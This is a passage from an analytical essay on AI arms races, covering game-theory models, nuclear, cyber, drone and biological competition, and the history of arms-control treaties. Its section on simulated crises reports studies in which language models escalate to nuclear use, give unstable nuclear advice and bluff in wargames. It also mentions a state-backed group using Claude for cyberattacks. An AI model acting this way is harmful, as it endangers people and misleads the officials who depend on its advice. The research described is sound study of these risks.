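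Roussel and colleagues assume that the two states agree on the cost, *C*, and leave differing beliefs for later work. A disagreement could ruin a pause. If A thinks *C* is 2 and B thinks it is 1, B races whatever A does, and A races too if it knows this. Both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but B would break any agreement that lacked penalties. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides what happens to everyone. Shared evidence about the danger might therefore encourage restraint more than expressions of goodwill would.

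The model's "pause" also differs from a real moratorium because one of the two states still builds superintelligence. If the states are level, each has an even chance of being the one that does. Under a real moratorium neither state would win, and the model includes no estimate of how much either would value that outcome.

### Playing out the race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu. They compete for researchers, computing power and data, and decide how much to spend on safety. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

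The players often behaved as critics of racing would expect. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and they usually sided with their own country as the race went on. The losing side often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players regularly stole model weights or research secrets. Cooperation was hard and usually required governments to take charge of the companies, and even then deception was common.

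Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, which counts against the idea that the first to finish will dominate. Fighting over Taiwan sometimes disrupted the chip supply, which slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

These games are weak evidence about what governments would do. The findings come from the memories of three facilitators, who were interviewed by someone independent but were also among the paper's authors. The designers wanted to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI. The game begins with something close to a race, so it can't show whether one would start. Players also know that nobody will die if they attack. Katzke and Futerman cite the game as evidence that a state falling behind might attack, but it mainly shows that people find such an attack plausible when they act out the part. Such games are better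 for finding moves that planners overlooked than for estimating how likely those moves are.

The experience made the facilitators more worried that a race would lead to war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states. They now think an agreement to protect both democratic and non-democratic governments is critical. Aschenbrenner would offer China a similar promise of non-interference, but only once it was clear that the United States would win.

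## How competition in AI speeds up other arms races

Competition in AI could make war more likely or more destructive even if nobody builds superintelligence. Armed forces already use AI to find targets, guide drones and search enemy software for flaws, so a state that falls behind in AI may start to worry about its other weapons too. The argument that AI competition intensifies other arms races has four premises:

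1. AI is an input to many kinds of weapon.
2. A lead in AI therefore threatens to become a lead in each of them.
3. Rivals respond in every field where they fear falling behind.
4. Faster weapons development and faster military decisions leave governments less time to negotiate.

Rendall and colleagues come close to arguing that competition in AI speeds up other arms races. They warn that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare, make the balance of power harder to judge, and lead each side to fear that the balance was shifting.

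Few people dispute that AI is an input to many weapons, but it is much less clear how far a lead in AI becomes a lead in weapons. AI helps with some weapons far more than others, and factories still have to build most of them. But governments can start a build-up because they fear a rival is ahead, even when it isn't, as happened with the supposed missile gap.

### Research, decisions and uncertainty

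AI can intensify an arms race by speeding up weapons research. If it helps one country's engineers design a better missile in two years instead of ten, a rival has to replace its defences sooner. AI can also make weapons cheaper, which lowers the cost term *a* in Richardson's equations and makes a runaway race more likely.

Competition in AI can also speed up decisions in war. Once one side's software picks targets in seconds, the other side may lose weapons while its officers are still deciding, so it has a reason to automate as well. Richardson's equations leave this out because they model military budgets. The main effect is on crisis stability, since leaders with less time to check a warning are more likely to act on a false one.

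AI also makes it harder to know who is stronger, and a cautious government will plan for a high estimate of its rival's strength. Suppose two identical countries have a reaction *k* of 1 and a cost *a* of 1.2. Cost outweighs reaction, so their arsenals settle. Now suppose each overestimates the other's arms by a fraction *u*:

dx/dt = k(1 + u)y − ax + g

The race runs away once *k*(1 + *u*) exceeds *a*, which here takes an overestimate of more than 20 percent.

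The effect is milder if each country buys only a fixed extra amount of arms because its rival has good AI. This works like a larger grievance, *g*. The arsenals settle at *g*/(*a* − *k*), so raising *g* from 1 to 1.5 lifts them from 5 to 7.5, where they stop growing. AI competition could therefore enlarge other arsenals without starting an endless race.

### Finding and stopping nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. To protect this ability, the United States, Russia and China keep some of their missiles on submarines, and Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks. AI could weaken this protection by combining data from satellites and undersea sensors to find the submarines and trucks. It could also guide interceptors well enough to stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence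 could do both.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon doubts that a nuclear first strike could succeed. He argues that it would have to destroy every submarine, missile truck, bomber and hidden warhead at almost the same moment, which would take thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions.

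Destroying all of a country's hidden nuclear weapons is difficult even when each attempt is very likely to succeed. If the victim has 100 hidden submarines and launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. At 99.9 percent for each, it is 90 percent, which leaves nearly one chance in ten that something survives, and a single submarine can destroy many cities. This calculation unrealistically assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. One flaw in the attacker's sensors could spare several submarines, and one successful cyberattack on the victim's command system could disable many launchers. But the attacker could not learn the true odds without attacking.

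The victim can also make the problem harder by building decoys. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that enough decoys could make it impossible for any computer to combine the sensor data in time. Commanders can choose routes by flipping a coin, which no intelligence can predict. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

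Missile defence faces similar problems. An attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably, overwhelm the defence with decoys, or deliver a bomb by torpedo or smuggler instead.

Fearon expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting states that are far behind in other ways, even if AI brings enormous economic growth. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

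This is a strong answer to the claim that AI would give one state a decisive strategic advantage, but a much weaker answer to the claim that AI intensifies nuclear competition, because many of the countermeasures are new weapons or riskier ways of handling old ones. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean by itself, seems to be partly a response to American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a near-perfect missile defence would tempt states to hide bombs in enemy cities in advance. Deterrence might survive, but the hidden bombs would create new risks of theft, accident and panic. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence in such ways could be costly and dangerous.

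He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely. The greater risk is a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack and believes striking first would reduce the damage. AI could make this worse without finding every submarine. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

The current nuclear arms race was already under way when AI became a possible factor in it. Vladimir Putin unveiled Poseidon in 2018. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. That build-up began before today's language models existed. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026 after years of worsening relations. AI may have since strengthened the case for more survivable weapons, but governments had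 plenty of other reasons to want them.

### Human control over a launch

Leaders may have only minutes to decide whether a warning of nuclear attack is real, so software that sorts the evidence faster is attractive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to link sensors and commanders across all the armed services, with AI intended to organise the incoming information and speed up decisions. One of the plan's five priorities is to connect nuclear command and control to the same system. Under such a plan, a person would still order any launch, but AI could affect what information that person sees.

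In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment of this kind. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

These pledges are worth having, but leaders give up little by making them, since few would want to hand over this power anyway. The pledges are also very hard to check. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would keep such a promise. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system, which could launch missiles with very little human involvement if an attack had killed the leadership. A weak state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has the most reason to build something similar.

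The pledges also don't cover advice from AI. A president with four minutes to decide and one recommendation on a screen is formally in control but may have little real choice. Rendall and colleagues add that officials could come to rely too heavily on AI in a crisis, and that an enemy might find ways to manipulate it.

### Cyber weapons

AI helps most directly with cyberattacks, because the weapon is software and no factory has to build it. The defenders who got early access to Claude Mythos Preview had about five months before anyone could download a Chinese model with similar abilities.

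How much those five months helped depends on how quickly people fixed the flaws that the defenders found. If they fixed half of the remaining flaws every two months, about 1,800 out of 10,000 would still be open when the Chinese model arrived. If fixing half took six months, about 5,600 would be open. AI can find flaws much faster than hospitals and power companies can install repairs, so most of the delay in defence now comes from human work.

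Whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the long run is still unclear. Fearon points out that a model good at breaking into systems should also be good at finding intruders. He adds that if both sides fear hidden intruders, neither can trust a complicated military operation to work, which may make both more reluctant to start one. But this restraint depends on each side doubting its own systems, and Rendall and colleagues describe a case in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already broken into its networks.

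States were attacking each other's computers long before they had useful AI. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. But the evidence that AI has sped up the race is much stronger for cyberattacks than for nuclear weapons. A group backed by the Chinese state used Claude to carry out attacks in the 2025 spying campaign. In June 2026, the US government treated AI much as it would a weapon when it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models.

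### Drones and targeting

The fastest build-up in autonomous weapons is in Ukraine. Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and film-maker, reports in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and expects to produce ten million this year. He attributes 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties to drones. Ukrainian companies work directly with front-line units and bring out new versions within weeks.

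AI matters in drone warfare partly because the enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that depends on that link is then useless, but one with a cheap chip and a trained model on board can finish its attack alone. Human pilots also cannot steer 10,000 drones at once or react quickly enough to shoot down 10,000 incoming ones. Ferguson concludes that only AI-enabled defences could stop such an attack, so each side's automation gives the other a reason to automate.

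The war in Ukraine and cheap parts started the drone race, and AI became part of it later. Other countries are now responding to what they have seen in the war. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced a plan to make 300,000 drones by 2027. Ferguson considers this far too few compared with Ukraine's output and the 8 to 15 million drones he expects Chinese manufacturers to make this year. The comparison is rough, since the Chinese figure seems to include civilian drones. He wants the United States to be able to deploy tens or even hundreds of thousands of AI-enabled drones a day. His proposal is the kind of response we would expect if the amplification argument is right.

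Fearon expects AI to help defenders more than attackers on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground where drones can see them. The front in Ukraine fits this view. Ferguson describes it as a strip 20 miles wide where soldiers often survive only minutes, and Russia can hardly advance through it. But drones can also threaten nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so states that worry about their nuclear forces now have to consider cheap drones as well.

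The American war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, showed how AI can speed up targeting. The Pentagon used Palantir's Maven system, which analyses images and other intelligence to suggest targets. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate does not show how long anyone spent checking each target, because many people worked at the same time and planners had probably chosen some of the targets before the war.

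One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in November, Newsweek described press reports in which American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir told reporters there was no evidence its software was at fault. That software reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

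An officer working from paper might have made the same mistake if the intelligence was out of date. But AI lets a force attack more targets before anyone notices that some of the information is wrong. A person may approve every strike and still have too little time to question each one.

### Biological weapons

Fearon worries more about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents than about states. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious germ, he argues, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. States have better reasons for restraint, since their enemies could retaliate and a germ might spread to their own people.

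Nobody knows how far AI has lowered the barriers to biological attacks. Brundage, writing in the same collection in September 2025, expected AI to make such attacks dramatically easier by the end of that year. But Fearon notes that a group that knows how to make a pathogen still has to produce and deliver it on a large scale, which brings different problems and gives the police more chances to notice. He also quotes a 2025 review by Nicole Wheeler, who found that experts "remain divided" on whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. AI companies take the risk seriously enough to put strong safeguards on their models' biological knowledge.

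Defensive research could draw states into a biological arms race. A government that wants vaccines ready has to guess which germs an enemy might use, and AI makes the list of possibilities longer. Testing a guess may mean making a small amount of the germ. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows work for protective purposes, but from outside such work can look just like work on a weapon. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to make a more dangerous form of anthrax to see whether its vaccine still worked. American officials called this defence, but a rival that discovered such a project could reasonably have started one of its own.

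Biological weapons research creates the worst kind of security dilemma in Jervis's scheme, because attack has the advantage and nobody can tell defensive research from offensive. AI could deepen the dilemma by moving more of the early work onto computers, where satellites and inspectors could not detect it. There is little public evidence that AI has already set off a biological arms race between states, but this is less reassuring than it would be for drones because the work would be secret. Unlike with drones, the United States and China also share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities out of other hands, because of the threat from terrorists.

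### Could faster progress make rivals safer?

In her essay in the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty is more dangerous than AI itself. In the years before AGI, each side knows that something important is coming but not how close its rival is or what that rival intends. The longer this lasts, the greater the chance of a fatal mistake. Faster progress would shorten the dangerous period if both sides could see it happening. AGI might then help governments forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, so that fewer crises would begin with a misunderstanding.

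Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap, although they did not stop the American build-up. AI could help with similar monitoring by searching satellite images for new launch sites. But software that helps inspectors count mobile launchers could also help a military target them.

Kreps's essay makes a better case for openness than for speed. She assumes that governments can follow each other's test results and the size of their training projects, but admits that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage. Racing strengthens the temptation to hide progress, so speed tends to reduce the openness her argument needs. AI has advanced much faster in 2026 than she expected (she put full AGI 15 to 30 years away), yet the leading companies still keep their strongest models private.

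Her hope that AI would help leaders understand each other also depends on how models behave in a crisis. Researchers have been testing this in simulations since at least 2024.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days of dealings among eight imaginary countries. In each run, a single language model controlled all eight and could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The model was not told that the world was simulated. Some runs began peacefully, some after an invasion and some after a cyberattack.

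All five models in the study escalated in some way, often suddenly, and most did so even in the peaceful scenario. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The five included GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Rivera and colleagues reported the results for that version separately because it did not represent models in public use. All five are long out of date, but some later models have escalated much further.

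In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, and random accidents occasionally made an action more extreme than the one the model had chosen.

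In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The next table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear warnings or displays | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
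| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases. Gemini chose all-out war in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side became less aggressive only a quarter of the time. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, and no model ever chose one.

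GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents kept predicting the restraint they had seen earlier, even when they identified signs of danger. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and assessed GPT-5.2's resolve as weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won. This is a problem for Kreps's argument, because forecasts that had been fairly accurate failed when they mattered most.

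Payne designed the games to be tense, which probably explains some of the violence. In some scenarios he told a model that its opportunity might not come again, and every game had a winner, whereas a real nuclear war might leave none. He set deadlines in only some scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story. Twenty-one games are also too few to give precise percentages.

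Jensen and colleagues tested the advice models give instead of how they play. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and eight models answered versions of them about 380,000 times in all. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

The gap between this and Payne's 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because he counted whole games. His games averaged about 16 turns for each of two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one. The rest probably comes from pressure that builds over a long contest and is absent when models answer single questions.

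The advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and on questions about escalation, all five answers matched in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, the same model sometimes recommended a nuclear threat or strike and sometimes did not. Models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear policies rather than bias.

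The language of a question can change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues gave nine models the same history of an imaginary conflict and asked for the next move, changing only the language. They found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. A model whose advice depends on the language used is a poor guide in a crisis, though people are inconsistent too, and the experiment had no human answers for comparison. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did include national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that models could be more aggressive than the experts.

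Another experiment, *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), turned the two-by-two games that describe arms races into 1,535 stories about dangerous situations. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons without knowing what the rival will do. Fifteen models each played against a copy of themselves. They reached the outcome that was best for both sides together in 61 percent of cases. The rate was 47 percent in prisoner's dilemmas, 57 percent in trust dilemmas and 77 percent in games of chicken.

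Scores for restraint in the prisoner's dilemmas ranged from 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Racing serves a player's own interests in a prisoner's dilemma, so the low scores partly reflect the game itself. The results in the trust dilemmas are more worrying, because both sides do best in those games by holding back. Presentation also affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, models chose the self-interested move about 91 percent of the time. A military planner who reduces a crisis to numbers might therefore get more aggressive advice. But another model, GPT-5.1, wrote the stories, and each allowed only one decision, so the scores are weak evidence about long rivalries.

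Cobben and colleagues also tried changing the rules. The most effective change was adding a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side, which raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. In the game of chicken, though, promises made outcomes worse, because models often pressed ahead when they learned that the other side would give way. Both sides pressed ahead in 6 percent of these games under the original rules, 26 percent when they could exchange messages, and 38 percent when they could sign contracts.

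## When rivals have agreed to limit weapons

Contracts made some of those simulated games more dangerous, yet real governments have signed treaties limiting battleships, nuclear tests, missiles and poison gas. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin explained why enemies might want such treaties in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Two countries can disagree about nearly everything and still both want to avoid an accidental war, suffer less if war comes, and spend less preparing for it. On this view, arms control can be an unspoken understanding rather than a treaty, and it can include buying weapons, such as missile submarines, because they make a surprise attack pointless.

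Governments also negotiate for selfish reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) names disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival as three aims, and argues that policymakers have usually pursued several of them together. Rivals can therefore reach an agreement without liking each other, as long as each expects the other to keep it.

### How quickly cheating has to come to light

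Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), worked out when restraint can last if two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma without knowing when it will end. The payoff from cheating on a restrained rival is *T*, from mutual restraint *R*, and from mutual racing *P*. The number δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is how much a player values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now.

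Suppose each player will race forever once it catches the other cheating. Mutual restraint is then worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A cheat gets *T* once and *P* from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With Axelrod's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 0.5. A more forgiving strategy, tit for tat, starts with restraint and then copies the rival's last move. It won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments. But if a player who restrains alone gets 0, tit for tat requires a δ of at least two thirds, because otherwise a rival can profit by alternating between cheating and restraint.

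The formula assumes that the rival notices at once. If it takes *n* rounds to notice, the cheat collects *T* in all of them, and the condition becomes

δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left-hand side is the weight the cheating side gives today to a payoff that arrives when its rival finds out. If detection takes four rounds, δ⁴ must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.84. The last column shows the results when cheating is more tempting.

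| Rounds before the rival notices | Smallest δ if T = 5 | Smallest δ if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Faster detection can therefore make up for a government's impatience. A negotiator can't make a rival government care more about the next decade, but can ask for satellite monitoring, inspections and advance notice of tests, all of which shorten the detection delay *n*.

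Restraint can hold even when detection is uncertain. Suppose the rival catches a cheat with probability *q* in each round instead of after a fixed delay. Restraint then holds if *q* is at least (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)). With Axelrod's payoffs and a δ of 0.9, a chance of about 11 percent per round is enough, because the rival will probably catch a persistent cheat fairly soon, and the cheat will then lose for a long time.

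None of this deters a government that expects a few undetected rounds to bring it a decisive strategic advantage.

### What inspectors might see

States could solve the detection problem by letting inspectors go everywhere. They seldom do because, as *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains, an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

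In their model, country A does the watching and country B may try to arm in secret. B's attempt succeeds in any round with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. B will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here *S* is what the agreement saves the two countries by preventing an arms race or war, *k* is what the attempt costs B, and *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A caught B cheating and the agreement collapsed. The left-hand side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain. If δ = 0.9, *S* = 2, *G* = 6, *k* = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, A must have at least a 19 percent chance of detecting each attempt. If λ is 0.2 instead, that chance must be at least 47 percent. An agreement about weapons that B can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

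That sets a minimum level of inspection. Inspection also has a maximum level, because inspectors may reveal so much about B's defences that A would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the agreement. B foresees this and refuses to admit them. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible, even when both countries would be better off with one. But if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the two countries could always agree, however great the temptation to cheat. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern when both countries can arm.

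Iraq is the most striking example given by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors to protect himself. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping Saddam's domestic enemies. Inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Recordings of his meetings support this account, but they don't prove that he would have kept an agreement if inspections had not threatened his safety, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

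Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, allowed much narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether each missile that left was the banned type without exposing the technical details of the others. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

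### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies military technologies by how easily an observer can tell them from civilian ones and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need to look more closely at weapons that resemble civilian products, but a close look exposes many unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used.

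| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few technical obstacles, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements rely on intelligence or restricted inspections, as with warships and tanks |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements need close inspection, which states can tolerate, as with nuclear materials | Almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons and drones |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table a "dead zone", and satellites had moved into it by the late 1970s. In the 1960s, military satellites looked different from scientific ones and satellites did few jobs. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without arranging any inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons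 failed. The Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove the Shuttle harmless.

The evidence comes from 29 cases, which Vaynman and Volpe classified themselves. Sixteen are in the top right of the table and only two, missiles and early satellites, are in the top left, so the claim that agreements are easiest in the top left depends on those two cases. The dead zone has five cases and only one agreement, on biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in the dead zone too.

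### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to the UN's new atomic energy commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority's inspectors would have free access, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system worked, the United States would give up its bombs.

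The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, banning and destroying atomic weapons first and agreeing on controls later, and it insisted on keeping its veto. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

The temptation to cheat was strong, since a single hidden bomb would have mattered in a world without any. Without inspectors, the United States could see little of what happened inside the Soviet Union, because its high-altitude spy planes did not fly there until 1956. But giving inspectors free access would have opened one of the world's most closed countries while the Americans still had their bombs. The United States had similar worries. A 1951 CIA report cited by Coe and Vaynman warned that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but disclose more American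 secrets. Politics might have prevented an agreement anyway, because Stalin was determined to have a bomb and Baruch would not give way on the veto.

### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 was much more successful. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers in a ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain, 3 for Japan and 1.75 each for France and Italy. The five countries scrapped dozens of ships and agreed, with a few exceptions, to build no new ones for ten years. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions and knew how much its delegates would concede.

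The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 provided for no inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in full view, and the British Admiralty thought that any "large excess would be readily detected". In repeated-game terms, a rival would notice cheating long before the extra ship was ready to use. But easy detection does not settle political quarrels. Lord Haldane's talks in Berlin in 1912 had failed because Germany demanded a pledge of neutrality. The Washington conference dealt with one such quarrel separately, in a pact about the Pacific islands that replaced Britain's alliance with Japan.

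Governments mostly kept to the Washington treaty's limits on battleships, but Japan and Italy built some cruisers heavier than it allowed. Competition also moved to cruisers because the treaty capped their size but not their number. A 1930 treaty signed in London closed much of that gap. Japanese nationalists resented Japan's lower ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The treaty's limits ended two years later.

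The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made airliners could switch to making bombers, so only inspections could have reassured the French about Germany. Coe and Vaynman found that Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how little it had in its arsenals, which the navy minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen this shortage, a British promise to defend France would have looked worthless.

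### After the Cuban crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline. It does not limit weapons, and it needs no inspectors because either side can check that it works by sending a message. Washington and Moscow have kept the link and modernised it several times.

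In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had hoped to ban underground tests too, but distant instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, because aircraft could detect radioactive dust from the other tests.

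The three governments have largely kept the treaty, which is still in force, although some underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders. Fallout declined sharply. But the treaty did little to slow the nuclear arms race, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

Governments often describe these two agreements as lessons from the Cuban missile crisis. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that Cold War false alarms made governments much more willing to limit weapons. The crisis was more than a false alarm, since both leaders saw how close they had come to war. But the test ban talks had begun in 1958, so the crisis probably sped up an agreement that both sides already wanted.

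### Missiles and missile defences

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country only two defended sites, soon reduced to one, with 100 interceptors each. If neither side could block the other's missiles, neither would need to build more to get through. In Richardson's terms, the treaty removed one reason for a high *k*.

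The SALT I freeze left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers, but the United States had more bombers and could put several warheads on each missile. The agreement did not limit warheads, so both countries added thousands of them without breaking it.

Each country monitored the agreements with its own satellites and promised not to obstruct the other's. A similar American proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles had changed more than the satellites had. American intelligence already knew in 1962 where the main Soviet space launch sites were, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and pads for space flights and for weapons. By 1971, military missiles stood in underground silos that were clearly distinct from space launch sites. Both changes helped, but there is no good way to separate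 their effects because they happened in the same few years.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The United States protested publicly but stayed in the treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. A sceptical occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The United States did wait six years for the Soviet admission, but the Soviet Union gained nothing from the radar.

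The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 after giving the required notice. It withdrew because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, not because of cheating. Even a government that can detect every violation by its rival may decide that it no longer wants a treaty's limits.

### Germs and gas

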